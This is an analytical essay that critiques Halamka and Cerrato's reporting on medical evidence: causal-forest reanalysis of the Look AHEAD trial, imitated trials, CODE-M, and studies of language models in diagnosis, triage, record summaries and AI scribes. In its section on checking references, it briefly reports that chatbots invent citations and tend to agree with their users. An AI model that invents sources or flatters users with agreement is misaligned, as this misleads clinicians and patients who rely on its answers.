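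The essay is less careful in explaining why this works. It recommends "randomly selecting" patients from a record system, but random selection only makes the sample resemble the population it came from. Random *assignment*, which Jones and colleagues used, makes the two groups comparable.

Cerrato and Halamka's argument is stronger when they invoke GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence. It initially rates observational studies below RCTs but allows a higher rating if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. There is some case for upgrading the rofecoxib study because the odds ratio was higher at high doses.

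### The Look AHEAD reanalysis

Cerrato and Halamka turn to machine learning in *Reexamining the Evidence Behind Evidence-Based Medicine, Part 2*. They briefly discuss language models that grade evidence, but their main example is a reanalysis of Look AHEAD, a randomised trial of 5,145 overweight or obese patients with type 2 diabetes. About half received an intensive diet and exercise programme, and the others received education and support. The trial stopped early because the programme did not reduce the combined count of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for angina. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of these events in the two groups, was 0.95 (0.83–1.09).

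Aaron Baum and colleagues suspected that this average hid patients who benefited and patients who were harmed. The usual way to look for them is to compare the sexes, then age groups and so on, one characteristic at a time. Baum and colleagues instead used a causal forest, a version of the random forest designed to find differences in how people respond to a treatment. It works roughly as follows:

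1. Divide the patients at random into two halves, one for building the model (2,450 people) and one for testing it (2,451).
2. In the first half, grow a decision tree. The algorithm searches the 84 variables, from blood sugar to snoring, for a split that leaves two groups in which the programme's effect differs as much as possible, then splits those groups again.
3. Grow 1,000 such trees, each from a different random sample of the patients, and average them. A single tree is easily misled by a few unusual patients.
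4. See which variables the trees relied on most, and use them to define a few simple subgroups.
5. Compare the programme with the control in those subgroups in the second half, which the trees have never seen.

*Causal Forests*, a set of University of Oxford course notes, also starts by dividing the data into two parts. The split guards against false findings, because a forest searching 84 variables will find differences even in noise.

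Two variables stood out. One was HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, and the other was a score of how patients rated their own general health. These are the results in the testing half:

| Patients | Events with programme | Events with control | Change in risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c of 6.8% or more, or lower HbA1c with good self-rated health | 167 of 1,046 (16%) | 205 of 1,055 (19%) | 3.46 points lower (0.21 to 6.73) |
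| HbA1c below 6.8% and poor self-rated health | 27 of 171 (16%) | 15 of 179 (8%) | 7.41 points higher (0.60 to 14.22) |

About 29 patients in the larger group would need the programme for 9.6 years to prevent one event. Cerrato and Halamka conclude that the two groups "cancelled each other out" and, citing their own 2020 book, that the original analysis had "falsely" found lifestyle change useless. Baum and colleagues also argued that the harm in one group had made the overall result neutral.

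The cancelling explains less of the neutral result than they suggest. The table's rows add up to an event rate of 15.9% for all patients on the programme in the testing half, against 17.8% for controls, so the programme did better there even with the harmed patients included. In the other half it did worse, with 16.2% against 15.2%, according to Healio's *Look AHEAD* (2017), a news report on the study. Much of the neutral result came from these opposite results in two random halves. If the small group had done as badly in the other half as in the testing half, the remaining patients there would have gained only about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 in the testing half.

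Later analyses of the same trial disagree with Baum's. Bancks, Pilla and colleagues (2024), in *Association of Lifestyle Intervention With Risk for Cardiovascular Events*, divided all 5,145 patients into fifths by HbA1c. The programme was associated with lower risk in the fifth with the lowest HbA1c (hazard ratio 0.68, 0.53–0.88) and higher risk in the fifth with the highest (1.27, 1.02–1.58). Baum's larger group mixes patients with high HbA1c and healthy patients with low HbA1c, so the healthy patients might account for the group's benefit. But a doctor following Baum's rule would enrol everyone with very high HbA1c, the patients who did worse with the programme in the later analysis. Bancks and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

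Other researchers have applied causal forests to the trial. Davis, Huckfeldt and colleagues, in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of an Intensive Lifestyle Intervention*, a 2024 conference abstract, found no variation in the programme's effect on cardiovascular illness or death. *Subgroup-Specific Cardiovascular Effects of Intensive Lifestyle Intervention* defines subgroups by mental health, duration of diabetes and a urine test for kidney damage. A doctor can't act on a subgroup that changes with each analysis. The essay, published in 2025, mentions only the first analysis.

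*Meal Replacements for Weight-Related Complications in Type 2 Diabetes* lists reductions in advanced kidney disease and depression, and more remission of sleep apnoea, among the programme's benefits, so the trial did not show that the programme was useless. Whether or not Baum's finding is right, it depends on Look AHEAD having assigned patients at random. It therefore supports getting more out of RCTs but not replacing them with records.

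### Imitated trials and "patients like mine"

By April 2026 Halamka and Cerrato were writing about studies that imitate randomised trials. Researchers describe the trial they would have liked to run, then search the records for patients who would have qualified. They group these patients by the treatment they started, adjust for recorded differences and compare outcomes. This avoids some common mistakes, such as counting only patients who survived long enough to get a drug, but it can't remove confounding by factors nobody recorded.

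In *Meeting the Challenge of Clinical Research in a Digital World*, Halamka and Cerrato describe two such projects on Mayo's data, one on heart failure drugs and one on blood pressure drugs and dementia. They give no results for either, and don't say whether the imitated heart failure trial agreed with a real one. Their example of the Platform's speed is impressive. Gelareh Zadeh of Mayo had spent five years collecting 2,154 patients with meningioma, a brain tumour, to study radiotherapy. With the Platform she assembled 6,545 in a few minutes. Records are the right source for one of her questions, how many patients had received radiation, because answering it doesn't require comparing treatments.

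The best evidence on how often imitations succeed comes from a project called RCT-DUPLICATE. In 2023, Shirley Wang and colleagues reported using US insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. The correlation between their results and those of the trials was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. They had chosen trials that insurance data had some chance of reproducing, so a typical study based on records probably does worse.

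In July 2026, Halamka and Cerrato's *Integrating Clinical Guidelines with Real World Data and Clinical Experience* described CODE-M, a tool for making such comparisons in the consulting room. The Mayo oncologist Svetomir Markovic and colleagues developed it for cancer patients when standard treatment no longer gives a clear answer. It finds earlier patients with similar tumours and treatment histories, aligns them at the same point in their illness, and shows which treatments they received next and how they fared. It also looks for clinical trials that the patient could join.

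Doctors can see why each patient matched and can change the definition of the group. This openness is welcome, but it also lets them keep adjusting the group until it favours the treatment they already had in mind. Closer matching leaves fewer patients to compare. Patients who got the more aggressive drug may also have been the ones fit enough to take it. The essay calls parts of the tool "indispensable" without reporting whether using it improved patients' outcomes or changed doctors' choices.

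### The breech-birth figure

Halamka used a similar comparison to find the fivefold risk for his relative's breech birth, a vaginal delivery after an earlier caesarean. In their June 2026 essay, Halamka and Cerrato call it a risk of "morbidity/mortality for the baby", but they don't give the number of births, the comparison group, the outcomes they counted, the characteristics they matched or a confidence interval.

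If 5 babies in 500 came to harm in one group and 1 in 500 in the other, the ratio is five, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 43. With 50 and 10 in groups of 5,000, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 10. A parent would also want to know the absolute risk and whether "morbidity" meant brain damage or a night under observation. Women who planned a caesarean but delivered before they could have one should be counted in the planned-caesarean group, or the comparison will mislead.

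The relative's ruptured uterus doesn't confirm the fivefold figure, which concerned harm to the baby, and the baby was fine. The chatbot advised that a well-trained doctor would reduce the risk markedly. If doctors with little practice at breech deliveries performed most of those in the cohort, the ratio could therefore overstate the risk with an expert. Hospital records may not show which doctors were experts.

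### Are the two standards consistent?

Halamka and Cerrato want prospective proof that algorithms work but accept retrospective data on treatments. There is a decent case for the difference. A hospital can test a new algorithm's predictions by running it silently on incoming patients for a few months, so a vendor has little excuse for skipping that step. A trial large enough to detect a side effect that strikes one patient in a million is impractical, and a doctor whose patient has no standard options left has to choose a treatment now. Data on a group of similar patients are probably a better guide than the handful the doctor remembers. Halamka and Cerrato also said in 2021 that an RCT is often best when there is time and money for one.

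But old records are better suited to judging an algorithm than a treatment. Researchers can run a model on last year's sepsis cases and count how many it would have caught. If they want to know whether last year's patients would have lived longer on a different drug, they must estimate an outcome that never happened, and confounding can bias the estimate. Halamka and Cerrato therefore apply the stricter standard to algorithms, where retrospective evidence is stronger. Their looser standard for treatments also suits their employer, which sells access to patient records, although that doesn't make their argument wrong.

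The defence works for Graham's study of rofecoxib, which looked for a harm and tested an explanation that a trial had left open, but not for CODE-M. CODE-M is an algorithm that informs treatment, so the January 2021 demand for prospective studies applies to it directly. Mayo could begin with an easier check, using CODE-M to compare two treatments that a completed RCT has already compared and seeing whether the data from its "patients like mine" lead to the same conclusion. A prospective study could then have some oncologists plan treatment with the tool and others without it, and follow their patients.

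## How the essays report studies of language models, 2023 to 2026

Before March 2024, Halamka and Cerrato had reported that ChatGPT did well on the medical licensing exam. In that month's essay, *Large Language Models Inch Their Way Toward Competence*, they pointed out that answering exam questions is much easier than diagnosing a real patient, and described two studies of tasks closer to diagnosis.

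### Difficult diagnoses

In *Use of GPT-4 to Analyze Medical Records of Patients With Extensive Investigations*, Shea, Lee and colleagues (2023) used the histories of six patients aged 65 or over at a Hong Kong hospital who had each waited more than a month for a diagnosis. GPT-4's main diagnosis was right for four patients, the doctors' for two, and that of Isabel, an established diagnostic program, for none. Cerrato and Halamka report these figures correctly, but they leave out how often the right illness appeared anywhere on a list of possible diagnoses. It did so for five patients with GPT-4, three with the doctors and two with Isabel. This measure is fairer to Isabel, which works by producing a list.

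Six patients is a very small sample, and choosing cases the doctors had failed to diagnose for a month was likely to make the doctors look bad. GPT-4 also benefited from the doctors' work. Shea and colleagues entered each history in three stages, and for one patient GPT-4 settled on tuberculosis only at the last stage, when the record already included suspicious bacteria in the urine.

The second study, from Google, is much larger. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used 302 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine. Twenty doctors listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each case they read, then revised the list using either search engines and other ordinary resources or those resources plus a language model called AMIE. Cerrato and Halamka report that AMIE alone included the correct diagnosis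 in its top ten 59.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for doctors without any help.

They next compare doctors who used the model with doctors who used search engines and books, but they get the measure and one of the scores wrong. They report "Top-20 accuracy 51.7% vs 36.1%". The preprint *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), which was available at the time, gives top-10 accuracy of 51.7% with the model and 44.4% with search. The model's advantage over search was therefore 7.3 percentage points, not 15.6.

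But 7.3 points may understate what the model added. McDuff and colleagues also report how many cases each group gained and lost when they revised their lists, and from those counts one can work out where each group started:

| Doctors' help | Correct before help | Correct after help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and other resources | 109 of 302 (36.1%) | 134 of 302 (44.4%) | +8.3 points |
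| AMIE as well | 94 of 302 (31.1%) | 156 of 302 (51.7%) | +20.5 points |

The search group scored 36.1% before searching. The AMIE group started lower, probably by chance, and improved by about 12 points more than the search group.

However, the benefit was in the length and coverage of the lists. Doctors put the correct diagnosis first about as often with AMIE (25.2% of lists) as with search (24.3%). Doctors with AMIE also did worse than AMIE alone, partly because they tended to stick to their first ideas.

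Cerrato and Halamka quote the researchers' own warnings, including that these puzzles don't measure a doctor's wider competence. They describe the doctors as "not board-certified specialists", which is misleading, because all twenty were board-certified in internal medicine. In the same essay, they praise a model that found 93.8% of patients with adverse social circumstances, such as trouble with housing or work, when diagnostic codes found 2%. They report this sensitivity without a positive predictive value.

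### Two kinds of hallucination rate

In February 2025, Halamka and Cerrato compared how often language models hallucinate, to help clinicians choose between them. They list rates from 1.3% to 29.9% from one analysis and rates of 28.6%, 39.6% and 91.4% from another. The two analyses measured different things, though a reader would naturally compare their rates directly.

The first set almost certainly comes from a test by the software company Vectara, in which each model summarised 1,000 short documents. Electronics360 (2025) names some of the same models among the best performers on that test. The second set comes from *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, by Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024). They gave three chatbots the inclusion criteria from each of 11 published reviews of treatments for the shoulder's rotator cuff, and asked for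 trials that met them.

| | Vectara | Chelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise a supplied text | Name trials that fit a review's criteria |
| What the rate counts | Summaries | References |
| Counts as a hallucination if | a detection program scores the summary below 0.5 | two of title, first author and year are wrong |
| Rate for GPT-4 | 1.8% | 28.6% |

GPT-4 is in both lists, and its rate in the second is about 16 times its rate in the first. A model that is given the text has much less need to make anything up. A clinician can use the figures to decide which model to trust only if the clinician's task resembles one of these two.

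Hallucination rates also depend on how hard the material is. Vectara later replaced its documents with more than 7,700 longer and more varied ones, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all hallucinated at rates above 10%. This doesn't show that they are worse than GPT-4, whose 1.8% came from the easier set. Vectara sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, so a harder test also suits its business. On a set of difficult questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

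Chelli and colleagues tested the chatbots of July 2023, but newer ones still invent references. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three newer models for 100 references each on the intensive care of brain injuries and illnesses. GPT-5.3 invented 27, Grok-4 50 and DeepSeek-V3 only 8. Across all three models, 55% of the references had an error, counting smaller mistakes such as a wrong year or page. Seifi and Seyfi had switched off web search and required exactly ten references per topic. The same chatbots would probably invent fewer references with search switched on.

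### Asking a chatbot whether its references are real

As a remedy, Halamka and Cerrato suggest in the same essay that users ask a chatbot whether all the studies it has listed come from real, peer-reviewed journals. If not, they write, "the LLM will often admit that".

There was already some reason to doubt a model's answer to a question that begins "Are all these references from real...", which invites a yes. Nature's *AI hallucinations can't be stopped* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Mirac Suzgun's warning that models tend to agree with their users. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) compared asking a model directly whether a paper exists with a better method, asking it in several separate sessions who wrote the paper. Models often gave different authors each time for an invented paper, but often recalled a real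 paper's authors. A clinician could use this method, though looking the paper up would be quicker.

The best test of whether language models can recognize false references unaided is *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026). The researchers gave 12 models real and false references and asked them to judge each one without looking anything up. The models caught between 48% and 92% of the false references and wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the real ones. The models that wrongly flagged the fewest real references also missed about half of the false ones.

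GPT-5.4 was somewhere in the middle, catching 76.7% of the false references and wrongly flagging 22.8% of the real ones. Suppose a chatbot has produced 100 references, 30 of them invented, and GPT-5.4 checks them at those rates:

| | Invented | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as false | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| Passed as real | 7 | 54 | 61 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The check reduces the share of invented references from 30% to about 11% of those that pass, but it also rejects 16 real ones. That's better than nothing, but not reliable enough to base a publication or a patient's treatment on. The example is rough because Kim and colleagues used mainly machine-learning papers and made most of the false references themselves, some by changing only a word or two of a real title.

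When allowed up to five database lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the false references but also flagged 48% of the real ones as false, because it tended to reject any paper missing from one database.

Halamka and Cerrato add that it is best to check the citations on the journals' own websites. This is the better advice, and a reader who follows it has little need of the first step. Checking only that a reference's identifier works isn't quite enough, since Seifi and Seyfi found three invented references whose identifiers led to real papers.

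### Curated sources and real patients

In the essay, Halamka and Cerrato also express hope for search tools built on medical literature, such as Consensus and OpenEvidence. Mayo has a stake in OpenEvidence. The idea is plausible because a tool that cites only articles it has retrieved should rarely invent one, though it can still choose the wrong article or misread what it retrieves. In a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, general models did better than specialised tools of this kind.

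The essay also compares how well models diagnose, and again it mixes different measures. It reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right in 41%, 54% and 33.9% of radiology quiz cases. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* confirms those figures, which count only a model's first choice. The essay then gives 84.2% for MedFound, a model that Chinese researchers built and tested themselves, but that figure counts a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's top three. Counted that way, Claude 3 Opus scored 62% on the radiology cases. Even then, the figures don't show which model is better, because MedFound was tested on different cases.

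In the second part of their critique of evidence-based medicine, Cerrato and Halamka raise a deeper problem, citing a review by Suhana Bedi and colleagues which found that only 5% of 519 studies evaluating language models in health care, or about 26, used real patient data. Most tested how accurately models answered medical exam questions. The finding strongly supports their case, and it also applies to much of the research they had reported themselves. Shea and colleagues' six patients were real, but McDuff and colleagues used puzzles that specialists had edited for publication. These put all the necessary clues in one place, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to find out which questions to ask.

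### Patients using chatbots

By April 2026 several companies were offering chatbots that collect patients' records and answer questions about them. In *Can Patients Trust Chatbots to Manage and Interpret Their Medical Data?*, Halamka and Cerrato cite an estimate that a third of American adults use AI for health advice, and describe two studies of how good that advice is.

In the first study, researchers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Health to triage 60 scenarios written by clinicians. Halamka and Cerrato say that the tool would have under-triaged patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure in 52% of cases, advising them to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. The 52% is the rate for emergencies as a whole, though their wording makes it sound like a result for those two conditions, which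 are examples of what the tool got wrong.

The essay also quotes a sentence in which dangerous failures are concentrated among "nonurgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)". The 48% looks like a success rate, though readers will probably take both figures as failure rates. Emergencies are the most urgent category, so they can only be triaged correctly or under-triaged, and if 52% were under-triaged, then 48% were triaged correctly.

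Sending half of emergencies to the wrong place is alarming, but the effect on real patients is hard to predict. The important symptoms are clear in a written scenario, while a frightened patient may leave them out or may go to hospital whatever the chatbot advises. The essay doesn't compare the chatbot with a telephone nurse or with people deciding for themselves.

In the second study, researchers examined how people use chatbots. They gave participants ten medical scenarios and had them consult an older general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o or Command R+. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

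| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named the condition | 94.9% | fewer than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | fewer than 44.2% |

Halamka and Cerrato conclude that the interface and how patients use it are part of the problem. That fits the first row, where patients using the models scored about 60 points lower than the models alone. It is less convincing for the second row, which matters more for safety. The models alone chose the wrong course of action in almost 44% of cases, so even a perfect interface would have given users a lot of bad advice. The first row also shows why exam scores are a poor guide to how useful a chatbot will be to patients. Again the essay has no figure for people without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the models helped or hindered users.

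### ChatEHR and AI scribes

The essays are more favourable to tools that doctors use. In June 2026, Halamka and Cerrato praised ChatEHR, which lets Stanford's clinicians ask questions about a patient's record and summarise it. They wrote that across 23,000 sessions with 1,075 users, the team "only discovered 0.73 hallucinations and 1.6 inaccuracies" per summary.

The word "only" understates how many summaries could contain errors. If errors occurred independently, an average of 0.73 hallucinations per summary would mean that about half of all summaries contained at least one (1 − e^−0.73), and an average of 1.6 inaccuracies would mean that about 80% contained at least one (1 − e^−1.6). Errors may well cluster in the longest records, in which case fewer summaries would be affected, but some of those would be very poor.

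The number of sessions makes the error rate more reliable only if someone checked the summaries from all of them. The essay doesn't report how many were checked or how serious the errors were. A wrong date for an old colonoscopy may do no harm, but a missing allergy could kill someone. Tired doctors also make mistakes in summaries, and comparing the two error rates would be the most useful evidence. Stanford deserves credit for measuring and publishing the errors, which is a good reason to hold ChatEHR up as an example, but given the error rate, clinicians should check the summaries against the record.

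AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Halamka and Cerrato, in *Is There an AI Scribe in Your Future?*, published in the summer of 2026, give a more balanced account of these and report results that conflict:

- The American Medical Association cited a study in which scribes saved doctors an estimated 15,791 hours and reduced their work outside office hours.
- A study in the journal JAMA of over 8,500 clinicians at five institutions found 16 fewer minutes of documentation time and about half an extra visit a week, with no significant change in work outside office hours.
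- A 30-day study at six health systems found less burnout and a lighter mental load.
- A British evaluation also found a lighter load and faster notes, but the notes were too long and there were more errors in the record.

The first figure sounds much larger than the second mainly because it is a total. The essay says elsewhere that doctors at the health system Kaiser Permanente used scribes in over 2.5 million visits. If the 15,791 hours came from those visits, which the essay doesn't say, the saving was about 23 seconds a visit. The quoted passage also converts the hours to 1,794 eight-hour days, but the correct number is 1,974. The essay doesn't say whether the 16 minutes saved in the JAMA study were per day or over some other period.

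The two studies seem to disagree about work outside office hours. The American Medical Association's report compared doctors who adopted scribes with doctors who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The other study lasted only 30 days, and relief at a new tool may wear off after that.

Halamka and Cerrato also quote a doctor who fears that fluent drafts will tempt clinicians to reason less for themselves. They answer that easing the mental burden "may offset" this. That is possible, but none of the studies they cite measured clinical reasoning, and saving a doctor's energy doesn't help a patient if the doctor misses a mistake in the note.

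### The prediction about perception

At the end of the March 2024 essay, Cerrato and Halamka were optimistic that language models would become competent assistants. But they thought it unlikely that the models would ever have "the subtle perceptive skills of an experienced human diagnostician", such as noticing a change in a patient's speech or skin tone. They made a similar point in June 2026 by quoting the nurse Adam Hart, who said that people have five senses and "computers only get input".

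Their main example already gave some reason for caution about the forecast. In McDuff and colleagues' study, AMIE did better than the doctors even though it had only the main text of each case, while they could also see the images and tables. This shows that a model can sometimes make up for missing images and tables, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because those cases depend more on knowledge of rare diseases than on skill at reading images.

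*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (July 2026) is more relevant. In it, 108 clinicians assessed simulated psychiatric interviews from video and sound, and GPT-5.1 assessed them from transcripts. The model's overall accuracy was 72%, higher than that of about 64% of the clinicians. Its lead was 2 points for depression, 8 for mania and 2 for schizophrenia, none of them statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. So the model roughly matched people who could hear the patient's tone and see the patient's face. But most of the clinicians were early in their careers, and the forecast was about experienced ones. The researchers had also picked GPT-5.1 from ten models partly because it did slightly better on these same interviews, which would inflate its results a little.

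*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a June 2026 study of senior physicians' ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, found that experienced doctors did better than language models. DeepSeek was excellent at summarising cases and listing possible diagnoses, but physicians were significantly better at deciding which diagnosis was correct. GPT-5.1 tended to include the correct diagnosis in its list but not rank it first. AMIE had the same weakness in 2023, when 59% of its lists included the correct diagnosis but only 29% ranked it first.

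The poisoning study tested judgement about written records, and the psychiatric study gave the model no pictures or sound, so neither shows how well a current model would read a patient's face or voice. A direct test would give a model and a group of senior doctors the same video, without a transcript or a tidy case history, then follow the patients to see who was right.
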